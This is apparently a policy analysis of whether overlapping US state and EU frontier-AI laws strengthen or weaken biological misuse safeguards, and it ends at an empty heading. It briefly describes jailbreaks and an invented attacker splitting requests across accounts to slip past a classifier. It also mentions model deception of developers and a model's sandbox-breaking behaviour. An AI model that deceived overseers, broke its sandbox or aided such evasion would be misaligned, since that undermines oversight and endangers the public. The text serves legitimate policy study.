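# Does regulatory fragmentation weaken or strengthen AI biological misuse safeguards?

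## What biological misuse safeguards are and who can require them

Biological misuse safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from helping someone make or use a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, build some safeguards into the model and others into the service people use to reach it. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and US federal agencies have set different rules related to these safeguards. This is regulatory fragmentation, which its critics usually call a "patchwork".

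Critics say fragmented regulation makes safety staff spend their time on paperwork and sends firms and users to places with weaker rules. Defenders answer that a developer under several regimes ends up following the strictest one, and that a second regulator can catch what the first misses. Both claims depend on how the safeguards work and what they cost.

### How a model could help an attacker

A general-purpose language model can answer technical questions, plan laboratory work and help work out why an experiment failed. This help is useful both to a biologist developing a vaccine and to someone trying to make a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker must still obtain materials, develop and test an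 agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. The risk across the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers rely on studies of single stages.

Developers treat the risk as severe all the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its reasoning in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Yet the same skills are useful in medicine, and a request seldom reveals its purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can disguise dangerous work as this kind of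 research. Anthropic accepts that it will wrongly refuse many questions and delay scientists' work, because answering a dangerous one could contribute to a catastrophe.

### The safeguards, in the order in which they act

Any single measure will fail against some attacker, so developers combine several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, catalogues most of these measures in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The taxonomy lists drawbacks for each measure but gives no figures for staff or computing, so the size of most drawbacks remains vague.

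Developers start with capability tests, which measure before release what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. Automated tests, in which software scores the model's answers, take little staff time once they exist, but tests with people take a great deal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Sixteen participants worked on a 16-hour research scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, drew attention to how much that model's risk verdict depended on such human-intensive work. Anthropic tests less extensively where the stakes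 look lower, and ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model (Anthropic, 2026). Testing does not block anyone's research, but it takes up the time of people with rare expertise, and critics of fragmented regulation fear that paperwork will consume that time.

Next the developer trains the model to refuse. Staff assemble examples of good refusals and of helpful but harmless answers, people rate competing answers, and further training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. The developer pays for writing and rating examples, extra computing, and testers who attack the trained model and send it back for repair. A model trained to refuse too broadly also turns away students and clinicians. The Frontier Model Forum found that every member firm includes this kind of training in its safety framework, the document that states which severe risks the firm tests for and what it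 does about them. Refusal training offers limited protection because it changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so a clever prompt (a "jailbreak") can get round it and a little retraining can undo it.

Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and intervene when the content looks dangerous, cover part of that gap. They use computing power on every exchange and add a delay. They also need specialists to define what content is prohibited, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows how hard that is. The company launched the model with almost all biology blocked because only a broad classifier was ready, and it estimated that waiting for a precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.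 In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related interventions in its tests.

Professional users gained much less from the update. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the company described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but its classifiers still stop most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A less capable model answers blocked requests, so the loss to science is the gap between the two models. That loss is smaller than a flat refusal would cause, but it is largest where the newer model is most useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that triggered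 any safeguard at launch below 5%, but this is an average across all topics and a poor guide to how often virologists are blocked.

In its August update, Anthropic removed most of the blocks and reported that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use work can serve good or harmful ends). If that is right, the safeguard lost little strength even though it now blocks far less. The number of refusals is a poor measure of safety, and a regulator who rewarded refusals would encourage developers to make classifiers broader rather than better.

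An attacker can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions or spread it over several accounts. In account monitoring, staff and software look for suspicious patterns over time, such as repeated questions about the same sensitive subject. This can counter the first tactic and, less reliably, the second. Monitoring requires reviewers and stored data, and it reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default data retention period of 30 days for safety monitoring on the company's Mythos models, which some companies with confidential research will dislike. Monitoring can also flag scientists whose ordinary work looks alarming.

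Vetted access restores some of the capabilities that classifiers block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a comparable route. In a British government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Great Britain*, OpenAI promises to give a new national biosecurity laboratory trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Somebody has to check every applicant, and the checks exclude people with good reasons but poor credentials, while someone using a stolen identity may pass. The checks also take time to set up. In September 2026, three months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* still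 described enrolment for scientists as coming soon.

The safeguards described so far work only while the developer controls the model. Keeping that control requires protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model on their own machines with no classifier, monitoring or vetting, and could train it to stop refusing requests. Preventing theft takes security staff and secure computing, and it slows the firm's own researchers by making the model harder to access, but it does not block outside scientists' questions. Open-weight models lack this protection by design, because anyone can download them. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found that they were quite comparable in capability to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. The Forum concedes in its own brief that safeguards on closed models may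 become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without any. For that reason, both RAND and the Forum also want barriers outside the model, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order.

### How much help there is to prevent

The best direct evidence on novices is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of its 153 participants, all with minimal laboratory experience, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The judges did not know which group a sample came from. The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks.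 Four of the 77 people with language models reached it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

Other results, however, favored the group with language models. They got further through the intermediate steps, and in an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that their success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the internet group. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

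The trial cannot settle much more than that. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they actually saw, they had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models dated from mid-2025 and ran without safety classifiers, which means that the trial measured the help that safeguards are there to withhold and tells us nothing about how well they withhold it. The team itself warns against reading the result as a worst case. (The Frontier Model Forum was among the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, though no authority over the design.)

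Public information about the biological risks of current models comes mainly from the developers' own judgements. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for scarce human expertise in making novel weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a safety document called a system card. In its summary of the card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but finds that it does not cross CB-2. Expert testers saw it struggle to produce new ideas, misrepresent papers after relying on their abstracts, and make scientific errors that a user from outside the field would miss.

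The CB-1 finding is more a precaution than a measurement. Anthropic wrote of a sister model that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. This is broadly consistent with the trial, which found no clear effect on older models but could not rule one out. The CB-2 finding is also uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then restricted dual-use biology on Opus 5.5 although the model had not crossed the threshold, and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same month with narrower safeguards. thezvi agrees that the November model falls short of CB-2 but objects that outsiders cannot tell what score would have crossed it. The strength of the safeguards therefore currently depends largely on one company's interpretation of its own tests.

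### What a rule can require

A rule-maker can intervene in this process with three kinds of duty, which do quite different things to a would-be attacker's chances.

A safeguard duty requires protection of a given strength. A law might forbid the release of a model unless its classifiers stop a stated share of attacks by skilled testers. An authority can also get this result without such a law. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Access to the model seems to have depended, for a time, on how well a safeguard worked. Safeguard duties are difficult to apply because someone has to define and test the strength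 of protection, and the CB-2 judgements show that developers have not settled on methods for doing so.

Under a document duty, the developer must write down, and usually publish, what it tests for and which safeguards it applies. This duty is much easier to legislate and check, but a developer can meet it with weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' frameworks and found that they described general safeguards without specifying which were well suited to biological risks. A published commitment may still strengthen safeguards indirectly if a regulator can punish the developer for breaking it, or if outsiders can see that it promises little.

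A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority about an incident, such as a theft of model weights or a failed safeguard. The report comes too late to prevent that incident, but it can lead the developer, and perhaps its competitors, to fix the weakness before the next attempt.

The effect of adding a second rule-maker depends on the duty. A second document duty requires the developer to produce another document, which takes some staff time and may add some scrutiny. A second safeguard duty can raise protection everywhere if the developer sells one product in all its markets, but the developer may instead treat each market differently. Fable and Mythos are sold side by side, which shows that one model can carry two levels of safeguards, and several firms' frameworks already provide for blocking users by country.

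The question is whether having several rule-makers makes safeguards stronger or weaker. A safeguard is stronger if a person with bad intentions gets less help from the model in causing biological harm. More documents and reports matter here only if they change how much help that person gets.

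## Where the rules agree and where they differ

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The European Union's AI Act addresses similar risks, and following a Code of Practice is one way for developers to comply with it. From January 2027, a company that sells a frontier model in both the United States and the EU will face all four laws. They treat biological weapons similarly, and the three states define the risk in the same words. The four laws differ more on which developers they cover, who checks a developer's work and what counts as an incident.

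### What each law requires

The state entries in the table below come from the laws themselves: AGORA's plain-text copy of *California SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU entries combine the AI Act with the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers do not have to sign the Code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

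All these laws use a compute threshold, measured in the arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training a model. The states set theirs ten times higher than the EU's and also count later rounds of training. They reserve most duties for a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
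|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP, plus smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates; no revenue minimum |
| Biological risk | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon | Same | Same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, within a longer list |
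| Casualty threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | No fixed number; one death or serious injury can make a "serious incident" |
| Documents | Published safety framework; report on each new model; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a published audit report | Safety framework; model report to the AI Office before sale |
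| Outside checks | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | Same | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
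| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

Published summaries do not always match the laws they describe. The most extensive comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois developers to report an incident. The enacted law gives them 72 hours, and the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework* also dates California's SB 53 from January 2027, while the law firm Goodwin (2025) dates it from January 1, 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly incident summaries on the later date, which may explain the confusion.

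SB 53 also covers some developers below the revenue line, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above it. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish a basic report on it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The same is true in New York and Illinois. However, the penalty clauses for these duties name only large developers, so a start-up with a very capable model would have to report a biological attack but would face no stated fine for failing to do so.

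Outsiders also have difficulty telling which models pass the state threshold. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the EU and state thresholds. All three date from 2025, so newer models are probably missing from the count because they lack estimates, not because they are smaller. California's legislature seems to have expected this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

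### Promises in place of prescribed safeguards

None of the three state laws requires a specific biological safeguard. They do not mention refusals, classifiers or vetted access, and they set no standard for how well any safeguard must work. They come closest by requiring developers to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights, but developers choose those practices.

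A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. The most important for biological misuse are the capability thresholds at which the developer acts, the mitigations it then applies, and its use of outsiders to assess them. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework. A developer that promises a classifier that stops 95% of test attacks therefore has a legal duty to deliver one, while a promise of "appropriate safeguards" gives the attorney general much less to enforce.

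New York's wording is slightly stronger. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will apply the RAISE Act and could use this wording to reject a vague framework, but the office has no track record yet.

The public may not see the most useful parts of a framework, because all three states let developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The exact rules of a biological classifier are an obvious candidate for redaction, since an attacker could learn from them. The developer must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

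According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to withhold high-risk models, but lawmakers removed that requirement. It would have come closer than anything else in the state laws to requiring safeguards.

The EU rules fall between requiring documents and requiring safeguards. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code fills in the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework matched to the Code. The template's testing section calls for valid and reproducible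 results, open-ended tests that look for unexpected behavior, and safety margins.

The Code also asks for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. It doesn't set a minimum standard of performance or require a particular measure, such as a classifier. Still, a European regulator can ask whether the protection is adequate, while a state attorney general can mainly ask whether the developer met its own commitments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. A developer with a weak biological safeguard and modest commitments in its framework therefore faces more legal risk from the Commission than from a state attorney general.

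### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (one vetoed and two still pending), the EU Code, the Seoul commitments that AI companies signed in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk. They differ in which companies, models, risks and sizes of harm they cover. The EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

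The legal texts support this finding, but the rules differ much less on biological misuse. The additional risks covered by the EU include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. They add to a developer's work in Europe but don't concern biology. Every regime covers help with biological weapons, so the main differences in scope are the size of the model and the size of the harm.

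The compute threshold matters if a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can give serious biological help. That number has no basis in biology, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. The EU's AI Office can designate such a model directly. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, once a year, and the legislature must then change the law.

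Another limit in the states' definition could matter more for biology than for most risks. The definition excludes information from a model if people can find it in a substantially similar form somewhere other than in a foundation model. Much dangerous biology is in published papers, so a developer might argue that a model that collects and explains those papers adds nothing that the law covers. The argument is weaker for a model that works out why a particular experiment failed, since no paper contains that answer. The three legislatures left open where the line between these cases falls.

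CSIS attributes the similarity between the rules more to the people and companies involved than to one government copying another. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. The same few developers lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. Bills that matched existing industry practice became law, while those that went further mostly failed or lost their strictest parts.

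The agreement is therefore poor evidence that the rules are strict enough. Legislators who write down what leading developers already do will produce similar laws whether or not those practices work. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator. (One of its two authors now advises a political group in the European Parliament, and the study argues that Congress should build on the state laws, which gives it some reason to stress agreement. On biological weapons, though, anyone can check the matching definitions.)

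Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further than CSIS, describing the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. That description is fair for the definitions and frameworks but less so for the deadlines and audit, because California allows five times as long as the other two states and only Illinois requires an audit.

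### A biological near-miss

An invented case shows how these rules would apply. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, staff at a large developer discover that a customer has spent three weeks getting virology advice from the company's newest model. The customer opened several accounts, split the project into harmless-looking questions and got past the classifier. Together, the answers amount to expert-level help with producing a dangerous virus. The developer closes the accounts and calls the police, who find some laboratory equipment but no virus. The model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and is sold in all three states and the EU.

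Under the state laws the developer does not have to file an incident report with anyone. Each state recognizes the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- access to, changes to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

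Nobody was hurt here, and the customer did the deceiving. The 24-hour rule does not help either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Read literally, these laws would not require a developer to warn anyone even if it believed an attack was a day away. Most developers would surely call the police, and other laws might require them to, but this is an odd gap in statutes about mass casualties.

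The result is probably the same in the EU, where a serious incident involves death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach. Tricking a classifier does not obviously count as such a breach. But the developer would have to keep a record. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission expects providers to track and document possible warning signs before a serious incident occurs, because this information is easily lost.

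The near-miss could still create duties indirectly. If a large developer has promised in its framework to retest whenever someone defeats a safeguard, it risks a penalty for skipping the test. If it keeps telling the public that its classifier reliably stops such requests, it may be making a misleading statement. An employee who assesses these risks could also warn the authorities, and California and Illinois would protect that employee from retaliation if the danger was specific and substantial. New York's legislators removed a similar protection from the RAISE Act.

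If the customer instead steals the model's weights and nobody is hurt, the states still require no incident report, because their definition covers only incidents that cause death or injury. In the EU, the theft would most likely count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, according to the law firm BCLP. The AI Office would therefore need a report by March 6. This difference matters for biology because theft defeats all the other safeguards.

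Finally, suppose that the customer makes the virus and releases it in Brussels. One person dies, sixty more become seriously ill, and the developer learns on March 1 that its model gave expert-level help. Now every regime requires a report:

| Deadline | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety authority, if more people are in imminent danger | All three states |
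| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | The office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Illinois' emergency management agency and its attorney general | SB 315 |
| Thursday, March 11 | The EU's AI Office | Code, 10 days after a death |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

The AI Office would then expect updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). If only ten people had fallen ill, the European duty would still apply, but it is unclear whether the state duties would. They depend on a "catastrophic risk" having materialized, which the states define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

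Even the shortest deadline starts only once the developer has the facts. Investigators might need months to connect an outbreak to a conversation with a model, and the difference between 72 hours and 15 days would then matter little. The near-miss offered the best chance to learn about the weakness in time to fix it elsewhere, but it is the case where no authority has a right to an incident report.

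### Differences that add, repeat or conflict

Another regime adds something if it requires a check or covers a case that existing ones leave out. It duplicates them if it only repeats their requirements, and it conflicts with them if a developer can obey it only by breaking another rule.

The EU adds a lower compute threshold, a duty to report incidents with few or no victims, and the power to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Illinois adds an annual audit, starting in 2028. An independent firm with technical expertise must examine whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, and it can read the unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. If the developer uses one framework in every state, regulators in California and New York can read the results too.

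An audit and an outside evaluation protect against different failures. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised, so a developer with a weak biological safeguard can pass if it promised little. An evaluator under the EU Code tests the model itself. The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have the necessary expertise.

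New York's office can later write regulations that require further reports or publications, including information about what happened after an incident. It could not use them to lower the Act's casualty threshold, but it might ask for reports on near-misses.

Most of the duplication is among the states. The ten framework topics are almost identical, so one document can serve all three, and each state accepts a system card as the report on a new model. Quarterly summaries of internal risk go to three offices, and an incident report would go to those three and Illinois' attorney general. New York and Illinois also require disclosure statements listing a developer's owners, addresses and contact people, and both charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme. None of this directly makes it harder to get biological help from a model. All three states let a suitable federal rule stand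 in for at least their incident reporting, and a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would accept the EU's safety requirements in a similar way.

These four regimes' rules on biological safeguards do not truly conflict. A developer can satisfy every deadline by meeting the shortest one, and a safeguard strong enough for the EU breaks no state law. The most likely conflict was between publishing a safeguard and keeping it secret from attackers, which the redaction clauses address. Illinois also lets developers restrict auditors' notes and make auditors read sensitive material on site. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

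Federal security orders are a more plausible source of conflict. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If the order had still been in force when the Commission gained its powers in August, a European request for access to either model could have forced Anthropic to choose between obeying the order and granting the request.

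## Whether compliance work displaces safety work

Even rules that never conflict can take time to follow. The diversion claim is that this time comes out of safety work. Few people understand both dangerous biology and language models, and each regime requires its own documents from a developer. The same few people must write or at least check the biological parts, which leaves them fewer hours to test models and repair classifiers, so an attacker gets more help from the models.

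Specialists are in short supply, as Anthropic's slow work on the Fable 5 classifier suggests. It is harder to establish that compliance takes them away from safety work, because lawyers could do most of the writing or the developer could hire more people. Some of the required work may also be testing that makes the model safer.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known warning came from OpenAI while California was debating SB 53. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported the company's fear of a "CEQA of AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 began as a simple check on environmental harm and became a source of long lawsuits over new construction.

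OpenAI's wording was narrower. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to California's governor, Lehane (2025) raised the comparison while discussing smaller developers and startups. The letter does not name SB 53 or mention safety staff. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". This is a weaker claim, that effort would be wasted rather than that safety would get worse.

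In the letter, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. His point about expertise is fair for biological weapons, since a state emergency office is unlikely to have specialists in dangerous pathogens. But SB 53 does not require the state to test models, so California was not competing with federal agencies for that work.

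An analyst at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (quoted by Albergotti). In a letter to legislators, reprinted by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the group said the bill would divert resources "away from innovation and the timely deployment of beneficial AI technologies" and make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of addressing demonstrable harms.

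The letter's argument is close to the opposite of the diversion claim. One of those hypothetical risks is a biological attack aided by an AI model, which biosecurity staff already work to prepare for. If the letter is right, SB 53 would shift staff time from new products to biological safeguards, which may be bad for business but would not weaken the safeguards.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, wrote in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) that the RAISE Act risked "prioritizing compliance over actual safety outcomes". He pointed to two duties he thought redundant, an independent audit and a separate ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York dropped both before the law was final, although Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement.

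Most other critics worry about small firms. Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, warned that 50 compliance regimes would burden startups. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most, with age-verification laws among his examples. The state laws on catastrophic risk place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so these complaints have little bearing on the people who build biological safeguards.

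Companies may say more in private. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry was taking its complaints about needless paperwork mostly to the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, instead of publishing them, so outsiders cannot assess them. Frequent repetition also makes the public complaints harder to assess. R Street Institute's column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* repeats the "paperwork" criticism in a paragraph that its author acknowledges ChatGPT largely wrote.

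### How extra regimes add up

A simple model separates the cost of having any rules from the cost of having several. Let the first regime take *h₁* hours a year. Each further regime *i* would take *hᵢ* hours on its own, but a share *oᵢ* of that work overlaps with what the developer has already done. The total is then:

**Total hours = h₁ + h₂(1 − o₂) + h₃(1 − o₃) + … + hₙ(1 − oₙ)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer faces five regimes that each require 1,000 hours of compliance work. With no overlap, it needs 5,000 hours. With 80% overlap, the first regime still takes 1,000 hours but the other four take only 200 each, for a total of 1,800. A single federal law requiring 1,000 hours could save only the hours added by fragmentation, which are 4,000 in the first case and 800 in the second.

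The diversion claim also depends on who does the compliance work. Suppose the developer employs five biosecurity specialists, who work 10,000 hours a year in total. If they did a tenth of the compliance work, they would spend 500 hours on it without overlap (5% of their time) and 180 hours with 80% overlap (just under 2%). If they did half of it, they would spend 25% and 9% of their time. The specialists' share of the work therefore matters about as much as the overlap, but critics of the patchwork say much less about that share.

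Even a small loss of specialists' time could reduce safety if it comes just before a release. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the day of release, when the specialists needed for the report may still be finishing their tests. Losing 50 hours of their time in the week before a launch could weaken safety more than losing 200 hours spread over the year.

### What determines the overlap

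California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, the main compliance documents, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers biological threats among others, and uses it for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". A second state with the same requirements should therefore add little work for the company's biologists.

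That company now has two documents, because it kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. The law may have added some writing even for a developer that already had a framework. But the extra document came with the first regime, so replacing several regimes with one would not remove it.

Compliance work overlaps less where the rules differ. Another law firm, Wiley, describes the RAISE Act as "another unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), pointing to its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The shorter deadline probably takes little of biologists' time, because lawyers can adapt one report for each state. But they would lose that time during an emergency, when the specialists ought to be fixing the safeguard.

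A developer can send one framework to four authorities, but each may then ask different questions about it, which could reduce the overlap in compliance work more than differences in the required documents do. An Illinois auditor may want proof that the developer ran the virology tests it promised, while the EU's AI Office asks whether those tests were good enough. A lawyer can't answer the second question alone. The work left after sharing the documents is therefore probably the work that most needs a biologist. This is the critics' best argument that compliance displaces safety work, although the same work is also the most likely to expose a weak safeguard.

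### What the published estimates measure

Nobody appears to have measured how many hours of safety work any of these laws has displaced. No frontier developer seems to have published how many biosecurity specialists it employs or how they divide their time, and no safety team has publicly described dropping tests to write compliance documents. The official estimates for SB 53 cover the state's costs, not developers'. The California Senate Rules Committee estimated that the Department of Justice would spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. There also appears to be no official estimate of the hours developers spend complying with the EU Code.

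The figures that do exist measure total compliance hours:

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Hours for one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule for advanced models, 2024 | US Department of Commerce | 333 a year, if 15 companies report |
| The same rule, first year | Three language models | About 280, 380 and 1,140 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill, first year | Several language models | 1,070 to 2,810 |
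| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill, later years | Several language models | 280 to 1,600 |

The official figure comes from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wanted quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that the bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies". That is at least 333 hours per company, or 1,000 if only five companies report. Three trade groups, including CCIA, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low.

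Both sides have an incentive to get such numbers wrong, and the people who produce them often use poor methods. Rinehart cites a federal audit of 200 official paperwork estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart's own method is no more reliable. For the RAISE Act, he used leading language models to estimate from the bill's text how many hours compliance would take. Models can list the tasks in a statute, but they have no records of how long a developer's staff take to do them. The version they were given also included audits and other duties that the final law lacks, so the estimates are probably too high for the law that takes effect in January 2027.

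Even so, they give a sense of scale. Suppose that California, New York, Illinois and the EU each require 2,810 hours of work, his highest first-year figure. With no overlap, a developer would spend 11,240 hours, the annual work of five to six full-time employees. With 80% overlap, it would spend about 4,500 hours, or a little over two employees' time. The EU may well take more hours because it expects outside evaluation of the model. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, this is a small expense, and the work would threaten biological safeguards only if a large part of it fell on a very small team.

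A developer could settle much of this question by publishing how many hours its biosecurity staff spent on tests, safeguards and regulatory documents in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and in each year since.

### What cybersecurity suggests

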